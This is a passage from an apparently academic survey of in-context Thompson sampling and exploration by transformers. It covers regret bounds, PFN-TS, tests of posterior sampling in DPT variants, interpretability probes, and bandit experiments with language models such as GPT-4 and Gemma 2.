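The proof first considers a simulator that draws the true rewards from the model's predictions. In this simulator the program's posterior draws are exact, so a known bound for Thompson sampling gives the first term. The KL divergence between real and simulated tables is $K$ times the excess loss. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, including regret per round, therefore differs between the simulator and the real task by at most the second term.

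This bound contains no distribution ratio, unlike the bound of Lin and colleagues for best-action labels. The player's choices determine which table entries it reveals and in what order, but exchangeability makes the order irrelevant. The loss on complete sequences covers every entry that any player could reveal.

The bound still requires very accurate predictions. With ten arms and 500 rounds, the first term is 0.15 per round. To keep the second below 0.05, the excess loss must be under 0.0005 for a whole sequence, or a millionth per prediction. Such a small excess is easier to achieve if the model's only error is a slightly wrong prior, because the total excess then never exceeds the KL divergence between the two priors, however long the sequence. If the model for the two-armed example puts the share of good Bs at 39% instead of 40%, the divergence is 0.0002 and the penalty is about 0.01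 per round, or 2 over 200 rounds. Simchowitz and colleagues' total-variation bound is 240 in this case, although no player could lose more than 60. Their bound is more useful when training omits a rare kind of task, because the KL divergence between the priors is then infinite and the excess loss grows in proportion to $T$.

The penalty per round does not shrink as $T$ grows, and Cai and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general. In their example, a safe arm succeeds half the time, and a risky arm succeeds with probability 0.75 or 0.25, each equally likely. A model that gives the 0.75 case a prior probability of $1/T^2$ almost never tries the risky arm, so it loses 0.25 per round whenever that case is true. The prior in this example gets worse as the horizon grows, so the result does not contradict the claim that a model with a fixed prior containing a grain of truth eventually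 recovers.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, extend the method to problems where each round brings a new context. The program generates the missing rewards and future contexts, fits a policy to the completed table, and follows that policy for one round. The bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\,H}{2T}}+\sqrt{2\big(\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)\big)},$$

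where $\ell$ now sums over all arms and $H$ is the entropy of the best policy's choices, given the contexts and any prior information about the task. For two actions and a linear policy with $d$ inputs, $H$ is of order $d\log T$. The theorem also assumes that contexts do not depend on earlier rewards and that their distribution is known. Regret here is relative to the policy that the designer's fitting method would choose from complete data. The designer can build in fairness or resource limits this way, but low regret against a poor class of policies does not mean high reward.

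### Experiments with generated rewards

Cai and colleagues first tested the method on simulated tasks with ten arms, where two numbers describing each arm determined a two-peaked prior for its success rate. After training on 2,500 arms, the method had almost the same regret as Thompson sampling with the true prior. A version limited to single-peaked priors did worse.

They then simulated news recommendation with click rates from a Microsoft dataset, rescaled to centre on 0.5. A language model, DistilBERT, read each headline and passed its output to the reward predictor, which was trained on 9,122 articles. On held-out articles, intervals built from the generated averages contained the true click rate as often as they should, while intervals from an ensemble of 50 networks often missed it. Using headlines gave the lowest regret, but it was only modestly lower than that of Thompson sampling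 with a uniform prior.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated problem and a news problem with user features, each with ten arms and 500 rounds. It beat LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling, and both greedy and partly random rules that used the same reward model. Models with lower prediction loss also had lower regret, as expected from the theorem.

In both studies, the reward predictor was a small network that received summary statistics, such as an arm's success rate and number of trials, instead of the raw history. The experiments therefore support the procedure of predicting rewards and sampling from the predictions, but they do not show whether a transformer would learn the right summary from raw rewards.

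### PFN-TS: posterior draws without generation

A *prior-data fitted network* (PFN) is a transformer trained on a wide variety of synthetic datasets to predict a new outcome from the examples in its input. *PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) builds Thompson sampling on TabICL, a ready-made PFN for tabular data, with no further training. It avoids generating rewards by measuring how much the network's prediction has already changed as real data arrived.

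Let $m_i$ be the predicted mean reward in the current context, given the first $i$ observations. If $m_i$ still changes a lot when the data double, the mean remains uncertain. PFN-TS computes $m$ after $t_0=2$, $t_1=4$, $t_2=8$ observations and so on, and estimates

$$\hat V=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{t_jt_{j-1}}{t_j-t_{j-1}}\big(m_{t_j}-m_{t_{j-1}}\big)^2.$$

It then draws the arm's mean from a normal distribution with mean $m_{t_J}$ and variance $\hat V/t_J$, and plays the arm with the highest draw. Doubling the data each time keeps the number of predictions logarithmic in the length of the history. An arm with 1,000 observations therefore uses only the first 512 until it reaches 1,024.

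Suppose an arm with a uniform prior has 1 success after 2 trials, 3 after 4, 5 after 8 and 10 after 16. The predicted means are 0.500, 0.667, 0.600 and 0.611, which gives $\hat V=0.050$ and a standard deviation of 0.056 for the draw, compared with 0.112 for the exact posterior. With only three changes to average, the estimate can easily be off by a factor of two, and here it is too small, which would lead to too little exploration. Tan and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the estimate converges to the right value with unlimited data, under conditions on how the predictions settle down. TabICL does not satisfy the exact martingale condition, which rules out systematic drift in the predictions, so the proof relies on a weaker condition. A normal distribution also can't represent a two-peaked posterior like B's in the running example.

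Theorem 2 bounds the regret by that of exact Thompson sampling with the network's prior, plus

$$2B_R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t.$$

Here $2B_R$ bounds the expected gap between two arms' mean rewards, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities of PFN-TS and the exact sampler in round $t$. The factor $T-t+1$ appears because one different action can change the rest of the run. With $2B_R=1$ and 10,000 rounds, keeping this term below 100 requires an average error of about two in a million. The theorem averages over tasks from the network's synthetic prior and covers only the version that keeps a separate history for each arm. It shows which errors matter but doesn't give a useful numerical bound for the benchmarks.

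The benchmark results are much better than the bound. Tan and colleagues ran eight simulated problems and eight classification datasets turned into bandit problems, with up to 10,000 rounds and five runs each. The table shows average total regret on six of them. BFTS is Thompson sampling with a Bayesian model made of decision trees.

| Problem | PFN-TS | BFTS | Linear Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
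| Friedman (nonlinear, simulated) | 233 | 680 | 15,691 |
| Linear (simulated) | 261 | 570 | 67 |
| SynBART (simulated from BFTS's prior) | 51 | 51 | 301 |
| EEGEyeState | 626 | 2,271 | 3,649 |
| Mushroom | 37 | 56 | 494 |
| Shuttle | 681 | 108 | 640 |

Among seven methods, PFN-TS had the best average rank on both sets, 1.4 on the simulated problems and 1.9 on the datasets. It did badly on Shuttle, where most of the seven arms give no reward for many rounds, which leaves little information for estimating the variance. In a replay of 10,470 decisions from a trial of phone notifications for people at risk of hazardous drinking, PFN-TS had the highest estimated value by the end but trailed BFTS earlier.

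Tan and colleagues also replaced the draws of mean rewards with draws of single noisy rewards. Regret rose sharply, which Cai and colleagues had also found. A greedy version was sometimes competitive, which can happen when contexts vary, so low regret on these benchmarks is only partial evidence that the posterior draws are good.

### Rewards or best actions

Predicting rewards removes the need for best-action labels, which are often unknown outside a simulator. It may also use scarce data better. Cai and colleagues trained a best-action model as Lee and colleagues did, with nearly the same network. The two approaches performed about equally well with 2,500 training arms, but the reward model did much better with 25. They suggest that rewards show how much better one arm is than another, which a best-action label leaves out.

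A trainer can also inspect the exploration rule before deployment by generating a thousand averages for each held-out arm, looking at their spread, and checking how often the true mean falls inside the resulting interval. If the rule explores too little, the trainer can change the quantile or switch from Thompson sampling to UCB without retraining the network. Making the same change in a model that outputs actions directly requires new labels and new training.

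These advantages require more computation at decision time. Cai and colleagues stopped each sequence after 500 generated rewards, which barely changed the regret. With ten arms, this still requires 5,000 predictions per decision, whereas a DPT needs one pass through the network. PFN-TS needs far fewer predictions, but 10,000 rounds still took a few hours on a high-end graphics processor.

Long sequences can also magnify a flaw that is hard to see in single predictions. Suppose a model for the two-armed example uses only the most recent reward and makes the best possible prediction from it. As it generates a sequence, the early rewards gradually stop affecting the later ones, so the averages of long sequences all approach 0.44 instead of splitting between 0.2 and 0.8. Only about 3% of sequences with 500 rewards average above 0.5, so the program chooses B first about 3% of the time instead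 of 40%. A longer but still limited memory delays the problem without removing it. The regret bound accounts for such errors because it adds up the excess loss over the whole sequence. A trainer should therefore measure the total loss over sequences as long as those the program will generate, rather than the average loss per prediction.

Another limitation is that the version of Cai and colleagues' method with a regret guarantee treats arms as independent. It fills in each arm's row separately, whereas a DPT can learn that two arms tend to be good together. Their general procedure allows a model of the whole table, but that model would be harder to train. They also assume complete reward sequences in their main experiments. Real records contain rewards only for the arms that someone chose, and if that person knew more than the records show, reward estimates based on them may be biased.

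Cai and colleagues suggest combining the two designs by using the reward model as a simulator to train a DPT-style network. The trainer would generate complete tables in advance, find the best arm in each and use it as the label. The trained network would choose an arm in a single pass, but errors in the reward model would carry over to it, and it would no longer have a separate exploration rule.

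## Testing whether a trained model samples from a posterior

Matching Thompson sampling's regret is weak evidence that a trained model carries out Thompson sampling, although researchers often judge models by their regret. In the two-armed example with only two rounds, suppose one player always takes A, while another tries B first, stays with B after a success and switches to A after a failure. Both earn 1.00 on average, which is a Bayesian regret of 0.24, but their first actions always differ. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can even explore by accident, through small errors in its output.

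### Action probabilities at chosen histories

A trainer can instead write a history by hand and compare the model's action probabilities with those of each candidate rule. The most useful histories are those for which the rules give different probabilities.

Suppose two arms have Gaussian reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. After $n$ trials, the uncertainty about an arm's mean has a standard deviation of about $0.3/\sqrt n$, which is 0.15 after four trials and 0.05 after 36. The table shows the probability that each rule plays arm 1 after each of four such histories. The UCB rule adds the bonus $\sqrt{1/n}$, which Lin and colleagues used for their bandits with rewards of 0 or 1.

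| Trials of arms 1 and 2 | Arm 1's average reward | Greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 36 | equal to arm 2's | tie | 1 | 0.50 |
| 36 and 36 | 0.1 higher | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.1 higher | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 36 | 0.1 lower | 0 | 1 | 0.26 |

The first and last rows identify UCB, which chooses the arm with fewer trials even when that arm is slightly behind. The middle rows identify Thompson sampling, which chooses the leading arm less often when both arms have few trials.

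Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, used these two patterns to study how people explore. They modelled the probability of choosing arm 1 as

$$\Phi\left(w_1V+w_2(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)+w_3\frac{V}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

where $V$ is the difference between the posterior means and $\sigma_k$ is the posterior standard deviation of arm $k$. A positive $w_2$ acts like a UCB bonus for the more uncertain arm. The last term makes choices more random when total uncertainty is high, and exact Thompson sampling has $w_3=1$ and the other weights at zero. In an experiment with 31 people, all three weights were positive, which suggests a mixture of strategies.

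This regression helps when a tester can see a model's choices but not its probabilities. It requires histories in which both kinds of uncertainty vary. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies a related analysis to language models that choose experiments. Total uncertainty hardly changed during those runs, so the analysis could not reliably distinguish Thompson sampling from UCB.

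*Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives a condition for identifying which candidate rule is closest to the model. The distance between two rules is the total variation distance between their action probabilities, averaged over the chosen histories. With two arms, the total variation distance is the absolute difference in the probability of choosing arm 1. If the model is within $\varepsilon$ of one candidate, and every two candidates are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, then that candidate is the closest by the triangle inequality. In the table, the closest two candidates are greedy play and Thompson sampling, with an average distance of 0.165 if the greedy player breaks ties at random. A model within 0.08 of Thompson sampling is therefore closer to it than to the other two rules.

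Wu and colleagues fix the histories before examining the trained model, so they can't pick ones that favour a particular result. On a problem where a model chooses which tools to consult before answering, models trained on the final reward came closest to the Bayes-optimal planner, while those trained on one-step progress came closest to a one-step lookahead rule.

The closest candidate can still be wrong, since the model's true rule may not be on the list. The Thompson sampling column also depends on an assumed prior, so a model with a different prior could fail to match that column and still sample from its posterior.

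### Two conditions that hold for any prior

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by testing conditions that every posterior sampler must meet, whatever its prior. They call a model a posterior sampler if some prior and some decision rule $K$ give its action probabilities after every history $H$:

$$\pi(a\mid H)=\int K(a\mid\tau)\,p(\tau\mid H)\,d\tau.$$

Here $K(a\mid\tau)$ is the probability of choosing arm $a$ if the task is $\tau$. In Thompson sampling, it is 1 for the best arm of $\tau$ and 0 for the others. The definition concerns only the model's outputs, so the network doesn't have to store a posterior.

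The first condition is sufficient-statistic invariance. If rewards depend only on the task and the chosen arm, the posterior has the same form as in the DPT proof, and reordering the history leaves its product of reward probabilities unchanged. With rewards of 0 or 1, the product is

$$\prod_a p_a^{S_a}(1-p_a)^{N_a-S_a},$$

where $p_a$ is arm $a$'s success probability, $N_a$ its number of trials and $S_a$ its total reward. With Gaussian rewards of known variance $\sigma^2$, the part that depends on the mean rewards $\mu_a$ is

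$$\exp\Big\{\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_a\big(\mu_aS_a-\tfrac12\mu_a^2N_a\big)\Big\}.$$

In both cases, the posterior depends on the history only through the counts and totals, so a posterior sampler must give the same action probabilities for any two histories with the same counts and totals. For linear bandits with known feature vectors $x_a$, the corresponding summary is the matrix $\sum_a N_ax_ax_a^\top$ and the vector $\sum_a S_ax_a$.

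The second condition is the martingale property. Suppose the model continues a history by itself, choosing actions and drawing each reward from its own posterior prediction. Its action probabilities will change along the way, but their average over many such continuations must equal their current value. The formula above says that $\pi(a\mid H_n)$ is the expected value of $K(a\mid\tau)$ given $H_n$. The law of total expectation then gives, for a continuation of $m$ rounds,

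$$\mathbb E\big[\pi(a\mid H_{n+m})\mid H_n\big]=\mathbb E\big[\,\mathbb E[K(a\mid\tau)\mid H_{n+m}]\;\big|\;H_n\big]=\mathbb E[K(a\mid\tau)\mid H_n]=\pi(a\mid H_n).$$

In the two-armed example, Thompson sampling initially chooses B with probability 0.4. A trial of B succeeds 44% of the time. Success raises the probability of choosing B to 0.727, and failure lowers it to 0.143. The average after the trial is $0.44\times0.727+0.56\times0.143=0.40$, the same as before. An imagined reward contains no new information about the task, so it shouldn't change the model's probabilities on average. Chen and colleagues adapted this idea from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), which applied it to the predictions of language models.

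### The tests and their results

An ordinary DPT predicts only actions, so it can't generate the rewards that the martingale test requires. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that also predict rewards:

- **DPT′** learns to predict the task's optimal action and the reward of that action.
- **GDPT** learns to predict the next action and reward in recorded runs of a Thompson sampler. It resembles Algorithm Distillation with an added reward prediction.

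All the models were small four-layer GPT-2 networks. The Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits each had five arms and 80,000 training tasks. The arms' means (Gaussian) or success probabilities (Bernoulli) were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The linear bandits had ten arms in two dimensions and 800,000 training tasks. Chen and colleagues tested each model on recorded histories ("offline") and on histories it had collected itself ("online").

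The test for sufficient-statistic invariance changes each history in ways that preserve each arm's count and total reward. *Sorting* orders the action–reward pairs from lowest to highest reward. *Reward replacement* swaps each reward for its arm's average plus random noise, adjusted to keep the arm's total the same. Bernoulli rewards must be 0 or 1, so only sorting applies to them. The test draws $N=5000$ tasks with one history each and records how much the change shifts each arm's probability. A Hotelling test, which extends the t-test to several quantities at once, checks whether the average shift is zero for every arm.

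The martingale test starts from one fixed history for each type of bandit and each mode. It generates 5,000 continuations and checks whether the average change in the action probabilities is zero. The table shows how many tests rejected this condition at the 5% level.

| Model | Sufficient-statistic tests | Martingale tests |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | not possible |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
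| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Both exceptions came from GDPT on Bernoulli bandits with online histories, where 13 of 15 tests rejected the null hypothesis. Most p-values were extremely small, and many were below $10^{-100}$.

GDPT nevertheless performed much like Thompson sampling in Gaussian bandits, both in regret and in the quality of its decisions from recorded histories, but its action probabilities on those histories differed from Thompson sampling's. Chen and colleagues conclude that performing like Thompson sampling does not show that a model samples from a posterior. That conclusion is right however we read the rest of their results.

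They also checked whether sensitivity to order explains the failures. For Gaussian bandits, they rebuilt DPT and DPT′ without position information, let every token attend to every other, and averaged the final states, which guaranteed that sorting had no effect. Every reward-replacement test still rejected, as did every martingale test for DPT′.

### Small p-values and small deviations

A small p-value from 5,000 histories is evidence of a deviation, but it doesn't measure the deviation's size. With five arms, a p-value of $10^{-100}$ requires a Hotelling statistic of about 471. An average change of about 0.003 in one arm's probability produces this if the change has a standard deviation of 0.01 across histories. No finite network computes a posterior exactly, so almost any trained model would fail the test with enough histories.

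The average change can also be small when sorting has large effects. The five arms of the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits are interchangeable in training. If a network treated them symmetrically, each arm's probability would average 0.2 over many tasks both before and after sorting, so the average change would be zero even if sorting greatly altered every individual output. In these bandits, the test therefore detects only changes in the network's preference for particular arm labels. Petrov and colleagues saw such preferences develop in transformers trained on reward. The rejections remain valid because sorting should not change a posterior sampler's output, but neither the p-value nor the average change measures how far the model is from a posterior sampler.

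Total variation distance is a better measure because changes in opposite directions don't cancel. Chen and colleagues plot the distance between their models and Thompson sampling but mainly discuss the p-values. A trainer should report the average distance and its upper range, computed against an exact sampler that uses the training prior. If the reference sampler uses a different prior, the distance combines the model's sampling error with the error from the mismatched prior.

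Even a small total variation distance from Thompson sampling can matter. In the two-armed example, when B's failures outnumber its successes by three, Thompson sampling still plays B about 1% of the time. A model that rounds this probability to zero is only 0.01 away, but it never plays B again. If a good B is played repeatedly, it eventually falls that far behind in one task out of 64. The trainer should therefore also compare the model's probabilities for rarely chosen arms with those of Thompson sampling as ratios.

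A model's deviation from the exact Bayesian answer is easier to interpret when compared with its effect on performance. *Universal priors* (2026) makes this comparison for a statistical estimation problem, using a prior simple enough to compute the exact answer. The transformer's distance from that answer was small compared with the answer's own regret. *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares a network that had learned to imitate posterior draws with a standard Thompson sampler that used the same Gaussian-process prior, a distribution over whole functions. Both had to find the maximum of an unknown function, and the network's approximation error made it do slightly worse.

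### Histories that training never produces

The altered histories are also extremely unusual. A random ordering of fifty different rewards is sorted about once in $3\times10^{64}$ times. With 25 successes and 25 failures, a random ordering puts all the failures first about once in $10^{14}$ times. Training on 80,000 tasks would almost certainly include neither kind of history.

Reward replacement creates a different problem because the replacement noise is more spread out than the training noise. Chen and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, but the replacement noise is uniform between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58. For a 50-round history with five arms, the chance of seeing so much spread under the training noise is below one in $10^{13}$. A network that treats the noise level as uncertain would reasonably give these rewards less weight and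 change its probabilities. It could still be sampling from a posterior, but under a different reward model from the one the test assumes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion for the ordinary DPT depends on this assumption.

An ideal model would handle even these histories correctly, since each has a positive probability density in training. But a finite training set provides almost no information about them, and the finite-data guarantees only limit average error over histories like those in training. The failures show that the networks did not learn the exact rule everywhere, though they may still follow it closely on typical histories.

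Random shuffling would be a fairer test. If a player chose arms at random with fixed frequencies, every order of its history is equally likely, so the shuffled history is as typical as the original. Chen and colleagues could not use random shuffling in their test, because the average change between two equally typical orders is zero for any model. The average total variation distance between the two outputs would work, because it would be zero for an exact posterior sampler and positive for a model that reacts to order.

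### Why an exact DPT′ would also fail

The martingale test requires each generated reward to be a fair prediction for the arm that the model has chosen. But DPT′ is trained with reward labels from the task's optimal action. When it generates a continuation, it draws an arm and then draws a reward as if that arm were the best, so the rewards are too high on average.

The two-armed example shows the effect on a perfect DPT′ after an empty history. It chooses B with probability 0.4. Its training labels include a reward from B only when B is good, so it generates a success 80% of the time instead of 44%. The average probability of playing B after this round is $0.8\times0.727+0.2\times0.143=0.61$. In the other 60% of continuations it chooses A and stays at 0.4. The overall average is

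$$0.4\times0.61+0.6\times0.40\approx0.48.$$

The model's own outputs have led it to settle on B without any evidence, even though every prediction it learned is correct for its labels. It fails the test despite having exactly the action probabilities of Thompson sampling.

With five arms whose means are uniform between 0 and 1, the best arm's mean is 0.83 on average, against 0.5 for a random arm. The gap shrinks as the history reveals which arm is best, and the tests started from histories of at least 25 rounds, but 5,000 continuations can detect a small remaining drift. Chen and colleagues state that DPT′ generates continuations from its posterior predictions, and their training procedure does not correct for the choice of label. The 80 rejections for DPT′ therefore do not show whether its actions follow a posterior, and neither do the martingale rejections for its order-insensitive version.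 Training the reward prediction on whichever arm the data-collecting algorithm played would fix the test.

An exact GDPT does learn the reward of the arm played. In the example, it generates a success from B 44% of the time, so its average probability of choosing B stays at 0.40. This makes GDPT the better test case, but even a perfect copy of the teacher fails if the teacher's prior is wrong, because the model's actions follow the teacher's posterior while its rewards follow the actual task distribution. For example, a teacher that starts with a uniform prior on B's success rate plays B with probability 0.5, but after one generated round that probability would average 0.485.

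This problem may affect the Gaussian bandits, because their true means are uniform and the usual Gaussian Thompson sampler assumes a normal prior. It should not affect the Bernoulli bandits, because their task distribution is the standard uniform prior for such a sampler. Two of the 15 online Bernoulli tests did not reject the null hypothesis, and only eight would reject it at a threshold corrected for 15 tests. However, all six tests that started from a history of at least 200 rounds gave p-values below $10^{-23}$, so the trained model did drift when started from such a history.

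That drift has another possible cause. Chen and colleagues describe the reward predictions of both variants as Gaussian. If that includes the Bernoulli models, they can generate a reward such as 0.4, although every reward in training was 0 or 1. A trainer who repeats the test should generate only valid rewards and use many starting histories, because a single history can't show how common the drift is.

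### Looking inside the network

A model could pass every behavioural test without storing a posterior in any recognisable form. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd number of ones (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026). All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of units that reliably carried the answer had two units in 10 of the networks, three in 19 of them and four in the remaining one. Finding a mechanism in one trained network therefore doesn't establish that another network with the same behaviour uses it.

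The closest study of a model trained like a DPT concerns navigation. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on best-action labels in 5-by-5 grids and branching mazes. The model took a record of exploration and a location as input and chose an action. Fang and Rajan looked for two standard methods, learning the value of each location and planning a path to the goal, and found neither.

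In the mazes, the researchers could decode a location's value only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the model through the whole maze. To test for path planning, they blocked the model's access to records of the locations between its position and the goal, and the model still chose correctly.

The model seemed to use a different shortcut for each kind of environment. In the grids, it worked out its own coordinates and the goal's, computed the direction to the goal and moved that way. In the mazes, its tokens for past moves encoded whether each move lay on the route from the entrance to the reward. The model checked for such a move at its current location and, if it found none, moved back towards the entrance. It computed much of this while processing the history and stored the results in the tokens.

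These findings show that training on best-action labels can produce methods specific to the task distribution, but they provide little evidence about Thompson sampling, because the goal's location is certain once the record includes the reward. The model never had to estimate an option's value from noisy rewards or choose whether to try an uncertain option again.

Wu and colleagues trained transformers to copy three algorithms, including a UCB rule for bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, and tested how well probes could reconstruct each algorithm's state from the trained network. For UCB, the state consists of the counts and reward totals that determine the confidence bonus. Reconstruction was much more accurate than with a randomly initialised transformer. They caution that such probes do not identify a unique internal algorithm, and a network can contain the counts without computing a bonus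 from them.

Probes can also succeed when the model hasn't learned to track beliefs. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trained transformers to predict sequences generated by hidden states, then used a linear probe to predict the exact Bayesian beliefs from their activations. The probe explained between 78% and 93% of the variation, depending on difficulty. But the activations of untrained transformers predicted the beliefs about as well, and so did a simple summary of the last four tokens. Mikulik and colleagues had the same problem with untrained recurrent networks.

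Interventions provide stronger evidence because they test whether the network uses the information it stores. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reports that internal features of the language model Llama 3 70B match temporal-difference errors, the gaps between a predicted value and what followed. Changing these features changed the model's later value estimates. Such an error signal helps a model learn from rewards, but it is neither a posterior nor an uncertainty bonus.

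None of these studies shows that a transformer trained on bandits uses an internal posterior or confidence bonus to choose its actions. A researcher could look for one using the histories in the first table. In one history, arm 1 has had four trials and arm 2 has had 36, and arm 1's average reward is 0.1 lower. The researcher could replace the network's internal signal for arm 1's number of trials with the signal from a history in which arm 1 has had 36. If the network uses this signal for Thompson sampling, its probability of playing arm 1 should fall from 0.26 to 0.08. If it uses the signal to compute a UCB bonus, the probability should fall from 1 to 0.

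## What the argument says about general language models

A general language model such as GPT-4 or Gemini can play a bandit if its prompt describes the task, lists the past choices and rewards, and includes a request for the next choice. Its weights stay fixed during play, as a DPT's do. However, *Can large language models explore in-context?* points out that the theory behind DPTs covers models trained specifically to make decisions, and doesn't establish how models with ordinary training will behave.

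### How ordinary training differs

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (roughly, a word) in a vast collection of text. They then tune it with human ratings of its answers and with reinforcement learning.

Language models are trained to predict text with cross-entropy loss, so the ideal output is still the distribution of what comes next. In a written record of trial and error, though, what comes next is whatever the writer did, and writers seldom record which action would have been best. The closest case in the theory is a mixture of teachers with next-action labels, where the ideal model infers which teacher it is imitating and continues as that teacher would. Chen and colleagues count a related rule, Bayesian imitation, as a form of posterior sampling. It draws a situation from the posterior and acts as people in that situation do, so a model that follows it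 explores only as well as the people it imitates.

Compliance fails too, because writers know things that they leave out of the text. Suppose a maintenance log records that a technician restarted a server, saw no improvement and replaced a cable. The technician may also have noticed an unlit lamp on the cable's socket and not logged it. A model trained on many such logs learns that when someone replaces a cable, the cable was usually faulty. If the model then chooses to replace a cable, it hasn't seen the lamp, but it may still treat its own choice as evidence that the cable is faulty, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

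Nobody knows the prior either. Without knowing how often each kind of decision problem occurs in the training text, a researcher can't compute the Thompson sampler that the model ought to match. Long bandit histories are presumably rare in that text, so the model has to extrapolate.

Tuning may push a model towards greedy play. If raters judge one answer at a time, the model is in effect playing a one-round task, and in the two-armed example the best policy for one round is to always choose A. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as fixing a program over many steps, can instead encourage exploration, because an early experiment may lead to a reward at the end. In both cases, the tuned model's output probabilities no longer have to match the frequencies of any labels, so they need not be posterior probabilities.

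The theorem therefore doesn't apply, but the model may still be able to explore. The theorem describes one way to arrive at Thompson sampling, which is only one exploration rule. A UCB player, for example, explores well without sampling from a posterior. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models explore.

### The first tests, in 2024

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their main task had five arms, one that succeeded with probability 0.6 and four that succeeded with probability 0.4. The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, including whether it hinted at the need to explore, summarised the history as a count and an average for each arm, or asked for written reasoning before the answer.

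In more than 60% of 20 runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped playing the best arm early and never returned to it. When the prompt asked for a probability for each arm, GPT-4 kept playing all the arms about equally. The only combination that succeeded on this task was GPT-4 with the hint, the summary and written reasoning. The table compares it with the same combination without the summary, over 200 rounds. The reward scale runs from 0 for the inferior arms to 1 for the best arm.

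| Player | Runs with no play of the best arm in the second half | Median reward | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 0.59 | 1,000 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.70 | 1,000 |
| Greedy | 47% | 0.60 | 1,000 |
| GPT-4, full history | 12% | 0.65 | 40 |
| GPT-4, summarised history | 3% | 0.54 | 40 |

The version counted as a success had the lowest reward in the table. Krishnamurthy and colleagues relied on the first column because 200 rounds are too few for abandoning the best arm to clearly lower the reward. Greedy play earned as much as Thompson sampling over those 200 rounds, although it stopped choosing the best arm in almost half of its runs.

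The successful GPT-4 player switched between arms much as a Thompson sampler does, but it ran at temperature zero, so it always output its most probable token. Its exploration therefore came from written reasoning about the history rather than from the random sampling that a DPT uses.

Falck and colleagues tested the Bayesian claim more directly in the same year, using predictions instead of decisions. They gave models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3 and GPT-4 a sequence of 50 random zeros and ones, had them continue it many times, and checked whether the predictions drifted on average, which would violate the martingale property. Most models passed on continuations of 25 values, but failures were frequent with 100. With Gaussian numbers, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a list of invented patients, each with or without a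 symptom and a disease.

Small errors at each step can explain the effect of length. If a model departs from Bayesian prediction with probability 0.01 at each step, it departs at least once in 22% of 25-value continuations and 63% of 100-value continuations. This is a problem for using a language model as the reward predictor in the method of Cai and colleagues, which generates hundreds of rewards per arm.

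On the binary sequences, GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be the reason, since the two newer models had undergone it. The ranking fits the expectation that tuning moves a model away from calibrated prediction, but the models differ in too many other ways to establish that tuning is the cause.

### Greedy play and poor arithmetic

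A player can fail at a bandit because it doesn't explore or because it can't work out which arm looks best. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested only whether models could work out the best arm. They gave each model a complete history of five arms and asked for the arm with the highest average reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse as the history grew longer and as the best arms got closer in average reward. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. The models tested in 2024 therefore failed partly because they couldn't average numbers reliably, which newer models can do on tasks of this size.

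They also tried a harder version in which the best arm depended on a context. On a text-based task of this kind, simple linear regression found the best arm about 70% of the time, even though the rewards were not linear. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did significantly worse.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured exploration directly in three sizes of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. The models played 64 ten-armed bandits for 50 rounds each. With written reasoning, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tried 40% of the arms on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models stopped trying new arms after about ten rounds. With 20 arms, the largest models tried 45%.

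Leaving arms untried isn't always a mistake when there are only 2.5 rounds per arm. But the Gemma models had clearly higher regret than UCB, so they were settling on an arm too soon.

When Schmied and colleagues filled the history with repeats of one action, the smallest model chose that action up to 96% of the time, whatever the reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, though it was still greedy. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from supervised pre-training. Self-delusion would produce similar behavior, because frequent actions in human records are often frequent for a good reason. But the experiment can't distinguish self-delusion from a plain tendency to repeat text.

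### Results from 2026

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it helps reasoning models to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In the task, one of four buttons showed red with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.5. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked at random, and then had to name the button with probability 0.9. A perfect player succeeded 67.8% of the time. People and the best language models both succeeded about 61% of the time.

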